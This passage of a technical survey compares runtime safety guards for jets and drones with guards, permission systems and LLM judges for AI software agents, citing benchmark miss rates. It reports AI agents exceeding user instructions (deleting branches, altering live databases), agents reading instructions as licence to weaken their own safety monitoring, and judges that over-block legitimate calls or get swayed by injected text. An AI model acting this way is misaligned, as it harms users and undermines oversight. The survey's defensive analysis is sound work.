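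The guard in *PACE* traces outside influence and checks each call against a permission that has a purpose, a budget and an expiry time. A request for toner, for example, might produce permission to spend 2,000 euros at approved suppliers by the end of the day. Only the user's authenticated request can create or widen this permission, regardless of what text the agent reads or writes.

Li and colleagues tested the guard on eight benchmarks with three model families. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14, and task success fell by at most three points. Their security proofs do not fully apply to the tested version, because it could restore a call that the origin check had blocked, which the version covered by the proofs could not do.

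### Using a second model as a judge

A second language model can judge questions that are hard to reduce to a fixed rule, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a report. GuardAgent and ShieldAgent are early examples. GuardAgent generated guardrails automatically, but Wang and colleagues report that developers had to adapt it by hand to each agent. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes ShieldAgent as deriving verifiable rules from policy documents. The later ToolSafe system judges each proposed tool call and returns feedback to the agent. Koch reports that, under attack, ToolSafe reduced harmful calls by 65 per cent on average and improved the completion of legitimate tasks by roughly 10 per cent.

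A judge has to suit the violations it should catch. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful text. The classifier flagged 85 per cent of a curated set of violations, but only 54 per cent of AgentDojo's injected actions. In both tests it wrongly blocked about a tenth of legitimate cases. Such a classifier can miss a purchase order to the wrong supplier because the order contains no harmful language.

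#### Judges in commercial coding agents

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code. Model-based classifiers approve or block the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic wanted to catch agents that go beyond what the user asked for, even when no attacker is involved. Agents had previously deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and had attempted changes to a live database. By August 2026 auto mode was the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

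In Anthropic's tests, as summarised by the blog gu-log (2026), the system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions, though with so few examples the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. It also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

The system works in two stages. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of real calls and missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 unwanted actions. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to about a twentieth of the first stage's rate, but let through more than twice as many unwanted actions. That trade-off may suit a programmer who can undo a mistake, but a company whose agent makes payments might prefer to use the first stage alone and accept more interruptions.

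BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that produced much worse figures. The test's designers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and made the instructions ambiguous. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81 per cent, and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate actions. The designers chose hard cases on purpose, so the 81 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use. A fixed rule can easily handle some cases of this kind. If two suppliers have nearly the same name and only one is approved, a lookup by supplier number can tell them apart.

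In OpenAI's Codex, most actions inside the sandbox run without review, and a separate agent, Auto-review, judges requests to act outside it. OpenAI reports that, in tests on internal use, Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of these requests and 99.93 per cent of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that about one action in thirteen needed review. OpenAI also reports that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that after a refusal it often found a safer way to continue.

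A high approval rate shows that the judge rarely blocks the agent, but not how many harmful actions it would catch. OpenAI tested that separately, partly on artificial cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Auto-review* also advises users who get too many review requests for routine actions to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the judge to approve them. Adjusting the sandbox reserves the judge for actions whose safety is less clear.

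#### Why judges make mistakes

*StepGuard* (2026) analysed 307 false alarms and 268 misses by a model trained to judge tool calls before they run. Many errors arose because the model gave too much weight to a sensitive tool or a suspicious context and too little to what the user had authorised. Such a model might refuse a legitimate change to a supplier's bank details because the tool looks dangerous. The most common cause of misses was failing to recognise malicious intent, which accounted for about a fifth of them. Other causes included misunderstanding what a tool does and overlooking harm that spread over several steps.

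A judge may also read an attacker's text, which can change its answer. Tiffany and colleagues limit the damage by asking the judge only a narrow yes-or-no question about particular values. Fixed rules still control which tools the agent calls, their order and the other arguments. An attacker who got the judge to approve the wording of an email could not change the recipient if a rule had fixed it.

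*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also uses a judge sparingly, sending it only 3.1 per cent of calls. Checks that take less computation, including one on where data came from, settle the rest. The system blocked 94.3 per cent of attacks while preserving 95.1 per cent of task success. In the same comparison, CaMeL blocked 99.3 per cent but preserved only 31.0 per cent. Blocking the extra five percentage points of attacks would rarely be worth losing most of the agent's usefulness in ordinary office work, but it might be for large payments. All these checks also add delay.

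### What carries over from aircraft

The X-62A's guard could simulate the jet for 40 seconds because the jet follows known equations of motion. No such equations describe how a supplier will answer an email or what a web page will contain tomorrow. A software guard can predict a budget total, but it usually cannot work out which later events an action will make unavoidable, so it relies mainly on the proposed call and the record of earlier calls.

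The set of possible actions is also open-ended. The jet's guard could slightly adjust the two numbers in each command, but a tool that runs Python code accepts any program, and there is no obvious way to find the nearest harmless one. Tiffany and colleagues disabled Toolathlon's general Python tool in all their tests, so their results apply to agents with narrower tools. Even a numerical adjustment can be wrong. If only 12 toner cartridges fit under the cap and the office needs 20, buying 12 without asking may be worse than refusing the order.

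A guard often has no neutral fallback, because refusing an action can also cause harm. If an agent has already cancelled an office's old toner supply contract when the guard refuses the new one, the office has no supplier. An injected instruction can also cause an agent to abandon its task, and a guard that checks only tool calls cannot prevent this because there is no call to block.

Nikolaou and colleagues partly address the problem of half-finished tasks by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. Their system converts a CaMeL plan into a state machine and tests it against rules about the sequence of actions, such as "every cancelled contract must have a replacement by the end". If a path through the plan breaks a rule, the system returns that path to the planning model for repair. The system simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also cannot determine in advance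 whether a supplier will accept the order.

Three principles from aircraft guards do carry over to software agents. One is that the guard should be independent of the system it checks. Safeguard did not rely on the autopilot's sensors. Similarly, the model that writes the initial rules in *Sapien* receives the user's request and the tools' documentation, but not the emails and web pages that might have misled the agent. This protection is incomplete because a model can still misread the request.

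Least intervention means refusing one call and explaining why, so that the agent can continue. In the Toolathlon tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent resolved 84 per cent of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31 per cent of refused calls led to an allowed call, often because the refused call was the only way to finish the task.

Refusing by default protects against actions that nobody thought to forbid. Shi and colleagues apply it to calls that match no rule, and Fan and colleagues apply it to arguments whose role is unclear. The purchasing agent should be unable to use a newly installed payment tool until someone has written limits for that tool.

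To keep the guard independent, the agent must also be unable to edit it, including its settings. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. The purchasing agent's account should therefore be able to read the supplier list and the spending cap, but only the company's staff should be able to change them.

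## What goes wrong when time is short

Even a guard that the agent cannot edit will fail if its answer comes too late. The guard has to sense where the vehicle is, estimate its speed and heading, predict where the fallback would lead, decide whether to intervene, and move the controls. The vehicle keeps moving throughout. In the earlier example, a jet flying at a fence at 200 metres per second had two seconds for all of this. Those two seconds might break down as follows (the figures are only illustrative):

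| Step | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Sense: wait for the next position reading | 0.1 s | 20 m |
| Estimate: work out speed and heading | 0.05 s | 10 m |
| Predict: simulate the fallback | 0.1 s | 20 m |
| Decide: compare the path with the limits | 0.05 s | 10 m |
| Actuate: roll the jet to 60 degrees of bank | 1.7 s | 340 m |

With turn radius $R$, speed $V$ and total delay $\tau$, the guard has to begin the turn at a distance of at least

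$$D = R + V\tau.$$

The 2 g turn has a radius of 2,350 metres, so any further delay moves the starting point outward:

| Extra delay | Extra distance | Latest start of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 2,750 m |
| 0.1 s, one more guard cycle | 20 m | 2,770 m |
| 1 s, a check by a language model | 200 m | 2,950 m |
| 5 s, a person taking over | 1,000 m | 3,750 m |

If the designer adds a one-second check but leaves the starting point at 2,750 metres, the jet can end up 200 metres past the fence. A wider margin is safe but leaves less room to fly freely. In a corridor 10 kilometres wide with a fence on each side, the jet can fly in any direction without interference only in the middle 4.5 kilometres. Allowing five seconds for a human to take over shrinks that strip to 2.5 kilometres. Slower vehicles lose less room, and the farmer's drone, flying at 10 metres per second, needs 50 metres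 of extra margin for the same five seconds.

### Late answers and late fallbacks

The time budget has to cover the slowest computation, not just the typical one. Suppose a guard runs ten times a second and normally finishes in 60 milliseconds, but one calculation in a thousand takes 400. About every 100 seconds, an answer comes late, and the jet flies 80 metres while the guard computes it. The quadratic-program filter in Kim and colleagues' road simulation met its deadline on average, but its slowest decision may still have been late.

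One remedy is to guarantee a worst-case running time. A simulation of exactly 400 steps does the same amount of work every time, so engineers can set an upper limit on its running time on a given processor. An optimiser that repeats its calculation until the answer settles needs a cap on the repetitions, and the guard needs a fallback in case the optimiser reaches the cap first. The processor also has to be fast enough for a worst case that rarely happens. Hobbs and colleagues note that limits on size, weight and power restrict onboard computers, and that designs often have to work on older aircraft. A designer may therefore prefer a simple climb or a turn at a fixed rate to the best possible manoeuvre.

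A switching guard can also keep a fallback ready by storing the safe path it already simulates from the state one cycle ahead. If the guard's next result is late, a separate timer starts the stored manoeuvre. This keeps the jet safe, but it causes a needless turn whenever the computer stalls far from any danger. The guard can avoid most of these turns by confirming in advance that the fallback would still work after another half-second of the agent's flying, but this requires another 100 metres of margin.

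A guard that waits until only one manoeuvre still works has no margin for delay. In the 2016 Auto GCAS rescue of an F-16, one more second of delay could have used up about a third of the height left at recovery. Starting earlier would help, but an activation with more than 1.5 seconds to spare can count as a nuisance.

### Violations between two checks

A guard running on a computer checks the vehicle at intervals and holds its last command between checks. In the earlier example, the barrier condition let the farmer's drone approach the fence at 2 metres per second from 4 metres away. If the guard next checks after three seconds, the drone will have flown 6 metres and will be 2 metres outside the field. Its speed met the condition at the first check, but the condition permits less speed as the drone gets closer to the fence, and the held command kept the speed the same. *Control Barrier Functions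 in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states more generally that meeting the barrier condition only at the moments of checking is not enough for safety.

The usual remedy is a stricter condition. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the margin now, $h_k$, with the margin at the next check, $h_{k+1}$, and requires

$$h_{k+1} - h_k \ge -\alpha(h_k) + \delta, \qquad \delta \ge L\,M\,T.$$

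Here $T$ is the time between checks, $M$ is the fastest the state can change, and $L$ is the most that $h$ can change per unit of state. If $\alpha(h)$ never exceeds $h$, at least $\delta$ of margin remains at the next check, and the vehicle cannot use up that margin before the following one. For a jet whose $h$ is its distance from the fence, $L$ is 1 and $M$ is 200 metres per second. $\delta$ is then 20 metres with ten checks a second and 200 metres with one, the same distances as in the time budget.

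This extra margin makes the guard intervene earlier or more forcefully, so designers try to keep it small. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows a small violation, which fast enough checking can keep within any overshoot the operator will tolerate. This approach suits a soft limit, or a fence that the operator has drawn a few metres inside the real boundary.

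The fallback has the same problem, because it also runs on a computer that updates in steps. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) therefore has the guard simulate the fallback with each command held until the next update, as it would be in flight. The safe set then matches what the computer can do, but the barrier function is no longer smooth, which complicates the mathematics.

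### Facts that change after approval

Suppose the purchasing agent's guard approves toner at 1,800 euros, and the supplier raises the price to 2,300 before the order goes through. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The guard in *PACE* copies an action's arguments before checking them, but that does not help if the order names only the product and the supplier sets the price. The problem has received little attention in software agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a July survey, found only two papers on it.

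In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) reviewed 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged that 56 could be affected by the gap between reading and acting. In those 56, the agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts as if it had not changed.

An attacker can also exploit the gap between an agent's check and its action. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a web page that changes a price while the agent is deciding what to do. The agent has already confirmed that the original price is within the user's budget, and the button has not moved, so its click buys at the new price. They tested ten open-source browser agents and found that the weakness was widespread. Browsers have no standard way to freeze a page while an agent decides.

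Combining the check and the action in one tool shortens the gap between them. Lilienthal and Hong did this for pairs of calls in a messaging environment and cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. This works only when the second call needs no judgment, because the model can no longer reason between the two calls. Someone also has to identify the pairs. Lilienthal and Hong's automatic detector caught only 25 per cent of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 per cent in the agent's own plans.

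Jiang and colleagues' system instead records changes to the page while the agent plans, and checks them just before the agent clicks. If a change could affect the action, the system cancels the action and notifies the user. This cuts the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, although a page that changes constantly could cause many cancellations. Where the supplier allows it, it is better to put the limit in the order itself. If the order carries a maximum price of 1,800 euros, the supplier's system rejects it at any higher price, even if the price rises during the gap.

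### How long checks on software agents take

Recent papers report guardrail delays from a fraction of a millisecond to many seconds. *AgentWall* (2026) applies fixed rules to an agent's file and shell commands. In *VIGIL* (2026), a language model translates written instructions into formal rules, and a logic solver checks the agent's actions against them. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second language model to check actions against a company's policy, for example in airline customer service. The last column of the table below shows how far the jet travels during each delay.

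| Check | Measured time | Distance at 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentWall*, fixed rules | 0.2 ms on average | 4 cm |
| *Agent-Sentry*, rules and a small classifier | under 10 ms per task | under 2 m |
| *VIGIL*, logic solver | 0.27 s | 54 m |
| *Agent-Sentry*, language-model judge | 1.2 s per call on average | 240 m |
| *PolicyGuard*, smaller model | 2.6 s (median) | 520 m |
| *PolicyGuard*, full-size model | 7.9 s (median) | 1,580 m |

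The figures come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The AgentWall figure also comes from just nine test commands, one of which the rules blocked when they should have sent it to the user for approval.

Designers can avoid much of the delay by using the language model less often. Agent-Sentry consults its judge on so few actions that the average delay is 0.073 seconds per task. VIGIL takes 4.38 seconds per task, but the translation accounts for 92.5 per cent of that, and an operator can do it once and store the result. In the customer-service tests in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, enforcing fixed rules changed the average running time by less than 7 per cent. By contrast, PolicyGuard's full-size verifiers added between 13 and 45 seconds per task.

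*SARC* (2026) calls a check that needs another language-model call "structurally suspect", because it can double the time per step and its answers may vary just as the agent's do. It recommends turning such judgments into fixed rules or a small classifier in advance. Some questions about the meaning of text do not reduce to a rule, however, and a few extra seconds hardly matter in office work, where a coding task often takes several minutes. For aircraft, the delay rules out such a check, because a 1.2-second judge would use most of the 1.5 seconds that Auto GCAS has to spare.

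Prices and balances are also more likely to change while the guard waits for a slow judge. The guard should therefore call the judge first and look up the price and the remaining budget last, immediately before it sends the order.

### Acting before the check has finished

Another way to hide the delay is to start the action while the check is still running. This works if the guard can undo the action. A coding agent can edit a copy of a file, and the guard can discard the copy if the check fails. But an email takes a fraction of a second to send, so a judge that flags it eight seconds later cannot stop the recipient from reading it. Even fetching a web page can be irreversible, because the request can send stolen data to an attacker's server as part of the URL.

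An aircraft cannot undo the distance it flies during a one-second check, but it can still turn away if the fallback works from wherever the aircraft is when the check ends. Guaranteeing that the fallback will work takes the same extra 200 metres as before, so running the check in parallel does not reduce the margin needed.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo. When the total reaches a level set by the commander, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue. If the agent misses a scheduled check-in, it may take only reversible actions until contact resumes.

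The budget helps against many small steps that add up to a commitment, but it does not control a single grave action. In Sahoo's worked scenario, each drone has a budget of 5, so an action with the maximum score of 1 would use only a fifth of it. Such an action needs its own approval rule. Sahoo calculated this scenario but did not test it on a real or simulated agent.

### How quickly people take over

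A person is often the last guard, as the safety pilot is on the X-62A. Most of the evidence on how fast people take over comes from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event, long enough for the jet to cover 544 metres.

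Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across conditions. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took about 1.3 seconds longer, and drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster. Drivers also took longer when they had more time available, so some of the slow responses could have been faster.

A designer cannot just put 2.72 seconds into the time budget. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from these outliers. Their participants also knew they were in an experiment, and an operator who has not had to intervene for months may well be slower.

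A fast response is not necessarily a good one either. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that quicker takeovers were associated with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This is a correlation, so haste may not be the cause. Even so, a driver's first touch of the brake does not show that they understand the situation.

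In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement MCAS would cause, but not the faulty sensor reading behind the failure or the other alarms that reading would set off.

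On the two accident flights, and on an earlier flight of one of the aircraft, the crews faced a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude at the same time. They did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A guard that hands control to a person usually does so when something has just gone wrong, so tests of the takeover should include all the alarms the person would face.

Monitoring is also hard when nothing happens for a long time. In testimony to a US House committee, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley cited 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. More automation can make this worse, because people tend to lose track of tasks they no longer do.

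### The Georgia Tech study

In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested how people supervise an AI pilot with and without run time assurance. They put 27 people, 22 of them with no flying experience, in a simulated aircraft cabin. Each had to identify ships off a coast while the AI pilot flew the aircraft. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons.

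Each participant flew eight missions, one at low workload and one at high workload with each of four kinds of AI pilot. The high-workload missions had 20 ships moving at 15 knots, and the low-workload missions had 10 ships moving at 5 knots. The basic AI pilot followed a search pattern, and the participant had to steer it around enemy ships. Another version had a safety filter that used control barrier functions to avoid the ships automatically.

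Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues compare these two versions in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. With the filter, the aircraft suffered less damage but the missions took longer. Almost all of the benefit came under high workload, because participants had little trouble avoiding the ships when there were few. The filter also made results more consistent between participants.

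But the participants seemed to know less about what was going on when they had the filter. After each mission they answered one question about it. Under high workload, 70.3 per cent answered correctly without the filter and 44.4 per cent with it, which matches 19 and 12 of the 27 people. The questions differed, however, which weakens this evidence. One example from the missions without the filter was how many enemy ships had appeared, while one from the missions with it was which quarter of the area had the fewest ships, which may be harder to answer.

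More worryingly, the filter gave no warning when it failed. This happened when the weapon ranges of several ships overlapped and no command satisfied all the barrier conditions. The aircraft then flew on towards the enemy, and participants who did not steer it away took damage. Eye trackers found no significant difference between the two versions in where people looked, so participants had not stopped watching the screen. They had apparently come to rely on the filter, and several said afterwards that they trusted it less.

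An alarm would have helped, but only if it sounded several seconds before the aircraft came within range. The filter also needed a fallback for when it found no solution, such as turning the aircraft back the way it came. Keeping people involved may help too. Under high workload, participants' awareness was highest with a third AI pilot, which could suggest a new search pattern that they had to accept or reject. That works for search patterns because there is time to wait for an answer, but not for avoiding an imminent collision.

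### A test pilot's case for accepting surprises

Major Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed YFQ-42A. His *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) describes the first live flight of the agent software on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and a speed inside a mapped area and decide for itself which way to turn. When it made what he calls an inappropriate turn, Search, acting as the monitor, sent it to a fallback heading the team had planned in advance. He wanted to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a mid-air collision.

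He could step in because supervising the aircraft was his job and an expert was on call. In combat, Search writes, a pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter may be able to give a drone only one command every five minutes, during which a drone moving at 200 metres per second flies 60 kilometres. Search argues that the Air Force should therefore rate a task as harder for the agent when the task requires commands more often than the operator can give them. One person might manage hundreds of drones patrolling fixed areas, but can land only one at a time with a joystick.

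If an operator checks a drone every five minutes, the worst-case delay before they intervene is five minutes plus the time needed to take over. With that delay, the operator cannot keep the drone inside a fence or prevent a collision, so an automatic guard has to do both.

Search also describes a patrol area that loses a corner. A human pilot would adapt easily, but an agent might cut the corner to cover more ground instead of flying along the boundary. He writes that under current guidance, correcting this would take an Air Force-level change or an amendment to the aircraft's manual, or nobody would correct it. Once someone gives a guard the new boundary, it can block any route through the closed corner, but it cannot judge whether an odd route through the rest of the area is a clever one.

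Search argues that unexpected behaviour can be correct and that operators should judge it on its merits. He says the Air Force is paying for improvisation, and might as well buy remote-controlled drones if operators reject everything they don't understand. He admits that his instinct as a test pilot is to stop when a machine surprises him.

That instinct is sound when there is no time to judge. Let $p$ be the chance that a surprising action is a mistake, $C$ the cost of letting a mistake continue, and $B$ the benefit lost by stopping a good action. Stopping is better if

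$$pC > (1-p)B.$$

If a collision would be a thousand times as bad as a lost manoeuvre, the operator should stop the drone even when the chance of a mistake is only about 0.1 per cent. A good record in training does not rule out an error, since, as Search himself points out, a bug in the latest software update can still cause one. Stopping also does little harm if the drone can circle safely until the operator has time to look.

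A reliable guard changes the comparison by making mistakes less harmful. If the guard keeps the drone inside its area and away from other aircraft, the worst result of an odd turn may be a few minutes of wasted patrol, so the operator can wait and see. If the guard enforces only the boundary, a nearby aircraft is still a reason to do what Search did and send the drone on a heading chosen beforehand.

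## What goes wrong when the guard cannot see enough

A guard that responds in time can still fail if its estimate of the vehicle's position is wrong. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) simulated a Segway driving at 1 metre per second towards a line it must not cross. Its position reading was always off by 0.4 metres. A standard safety filter used that reading to correct the driving commands, and the Segway left the safe set after three seconds.

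The filter's mathematics was correct, but its guarantee applies to the true state $x$, and the filter had only an estimate, $\hat{x}$. The guarantee covers the real vehicle only if the designer knows how far $\hat{x}$ can be from $x$ and builds a guard that allows for the difference.

### Four gaps in what the guard knows

Measurements can be noisy or missing. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) used a four-legged robot that tracked its position with only its own motion sensors. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent. This kind of error grows as the robot walks, until a position from an outside source corrects it.

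An attacker can also falsify measurements. In satellite-navigation spoofing, a transmitter sends counterfeit signals, from which the receiver calculates a false position. Random noise often averages out over many readings, but averaging may not remove a spoofed error because it can point the same way every time.

A guard may also have exact data on its own position and still miss other objects. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An object that drops out of view is usually still there, so a guard needs to keep it in memory for a while.

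A guard can also assume that any area it cannot see contains an obstacle. Ignoring reaction time, a car that can see 50 metres ahead around a bend and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can drive at up to 28 metres per second and still stop before a stationary obstacle. If the obstacle could be an oncoming car that drives just as fast and brakes just as hard, each car has only 25 metres to stop, and the safe speed falls to 20 metres per second.

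Finally, the guard's model of the vehicle can be wrong. The farmer's drone might brake at 4 metres per second squared when empty but only 3 with a full tank of weedkiller. From 10 metres per second, it would then need 12.5 metres to stop when empty and 16.7 when full, so a guard that used the empty drone's model for a full drone would brake about four metres too late. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a model that gives a range of possible next states instead of a single one. The guard can also compare each prediction with the next measurement and switch to the full drone's model if the drone keeps travelling farther than predicted.

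### Margins for the largest error

The simplest remedy is to work out the largest possible error and keep the vehicle that much further from every limit. If the position can be wrong by $e_p$ and the speed by $e_v$, a prediction $T$ seconds ahead can be wrong by

$$e(T) = e_p + e_v\,T.$$

Suppose the jet from the earlier examples is flying toward a fence at 200 metres per second, and its fallback is a level turn at 2.7 g. The turn brings the jet parallel to the fence about 15 seconds after the guard detects the danger. With perfect information, the guard could wait until the jet was 2,050 metres from the fence.

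Now suppose the position could be wrong by 50 metres and the speed towards the fence by 10 metres per second, because the guard's wind estimate is inexact. The jet could end up 50 + 10 × 15 = 200 metres closer to the fence than predicted, so the guard has to act at 2,250 metres. Most of the extra 200 metres comes from the speed error, so halving that error would cut the margin by 75 metres, compared with 25 for halving the position error.

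*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the same idea at every point of a simulated fallback. The guard starts the simulation from the estimated state and requires

$$h\big(\varphi_b(\tau,\hat{x})\big) \ge \varepsilon_\tau$$

at each time $\tau$, where $\varepsilon_\tau$ is the margin the errors could use up by then. The paper proves that if the estimate passes this stricter test, the true state is in the safe set, and that at least one safe command exists. The proof assumes that the error stays within its stated bound. If the designer allows for 50 metres and the real error is 80, it no longer applies.

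### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

A safety filter can include the error in its barrier condition. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced this method, and Cosner and colleagues combined it with a simulated fallback. The filter requires

$$\nabla h(\hat{x}) \cdot \big(f(\hat{x}) + g(\hat{x})u\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h(\hat{x})\big) + a + b\,\|u\|,$$

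where $a$ and $b$ grow in proportion to the largest possible error. The term $a$ covers errors in the margin and in how the vehicle moves by itself. The term $b\|u\|$ covers errors in what a command will do, which matter more for large commands.

For the drone 4 metres from its fence, the earlier filter allowed an approach at $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ metres per second. A velocity command moves this drone the same way wherever it is, so $b$ is zero. With a position error of up to $\varepsilon$ metres, the highest permitted approach speed is $0.5 \times (4 - \varepsilon)$. If the error can reach 1 metre, the drone may approach at 1.5 metres per second. If it can reach 5 metres, the drone has to back away at 0.5 metres per second, even though it may be 9 metres inside the field.

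With this stricter condition, Cosner and colleagues' simulated Segway stayed safe despite the same 0.4-metre error. They also tested the method on a real Segway that estimated its position with an onboard camera.

A function that satisfies the stricter condition can be hard to find, and for large errors there may be none. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee. The vehicle stays in the original safe set if the uncertainty is small, and in an enlarged set if the uncertainty is larger. An operator using this method should draw the fence further inside the real boundary.

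Rober and colleagues compared several filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle and reach a goal within a time limit. Each filter made 1,000 flights at each noise level. These are the results at the higher of the two levels they tabulate:

| How the filter allows for error | Collisions | Ran out of time | Computing per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
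| Fixed extra term, stronger setting | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Extra term that adapts to the error | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Command must be safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the vehicle's own motion only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Extra term learned by a neural network | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

At the lower noise level, only 0.1 per cent of flights with the standard filter had a collision, so a test with good sensors could easily have missed the problem.

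The filter that looked for a command safe in every possible state sometimes made the vehicle slow down or stop in front of an obstacle. If the obstacle might be slightly to the left or right, steering either way could be wrong. Rober and colleagues avoid this by taking the worst case only for the vehicle's own motion and using the estimate to choose which way to steer. After choosing a command, the guard can run a further check. If the command passes, it is proven safe for every state within the error bound.

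The learned version is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee. Rober and colleagues tested it on the walking robot, adding a sideways error of 15 centimetres to the robot's own drift. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten trials with the standard filter and in none with the learned one. Ten trials without a collision are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate as high as 26 per cent. The filter also had error bounds that covered both the drift and the added error, and an operator in an unfamiliar place might not have such bounds.

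### Accepting a small probability of a violation

Guarding against the worst case can be wasteful if the worst case is very unlikely. A guard can instead track the probability of each state the vehicle may be in, called a belief, and block an action only if the chance of breaking a limit is too high. Machine-learning researchers often call such a guard a shield.

Suppose the guard believes that the drone is 12 metres from the fence with 90 per cent probability, 7 metres with 9 per cent and 2 metres with 1 per cent. The agent wants to fly 5 metres towards the fence. A worst-case guard would refuse, because the drone would cross the fence if it were only 2 metres away. A guard that accepts a 2 per cent risk would allow the move, because the chance of crossing is 1 per cent.

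The guard uses Bayes' rule to update its belief with each new measurement. If the next reading is ten times as likely at 7 or 12 metres as at 2, the 1 per cent probability assigned to 2 metres falls to about 0.1 per cent. The result depends on the probabilities used in the calculation, so a guard that underestimates how often its sensor fails will be too confident.

Small risks also add up. A 1 per cent risk on each of 100 independent moves gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. An operator who wants at most a 1 per cent risk for the whole flight can allow an average of 0.01 per cent per move.

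Conformal prediction sets the margin from recorded errors without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. The designer takes $n$ past flights, records the largest prediction error on each and sorts the errors by size. To cover the next flight with probability at least $1-\delta$, the designer uses the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

With 99 flights and $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the next flight resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So if the 95th smallest error among the old flights is 180 metres, a margin of 180 metres will cover the next flight with at least 95 per cent probability.

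That condition fails if the weather changes, the operator installs a new agent that flies differently, or an attacker falsifies the data. The 95 per cent is also an average over many flights, so the margin could be too small on most stormy days and larger than necessary on calm ones. The method cannot replace the proofs that airliners need, because a failure probability of one in a billion would require records from about a billion flights to keep $k$ no larger than $n$.

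### When the guard can no longer permit anything

Uncertainty keeps growing while a vehicle has no new measurements. Suppose the jet loses its satellite signal in the 10-kilometre corridor from the earlier example. Its position error starts at 50 metres and grows by 10 metres every second, and the guard still has to predict 15 seconds ahead:

| Time since the last fix | Extra margin needed | Strip where the jet can fly in any direction |
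|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 200 m | 5.5 km |
| 60 s | 800 m | 4.3 km |
| 180 s | 2,000 m | 1.9 km |
| 275 s | 2,950 m | None |

After 275 seconds the jet can still fly along the middle of the corridor. After about eight minutes, the guard cannot confirm that even the middle is safe, and no command passes its test. It then needs a fallback, as the filter in the Georgia Tech study did. The guard should also act while some commands still pass, for example by ending the task after a minute without a position fix and flying to an area where ground radar can supply a position.

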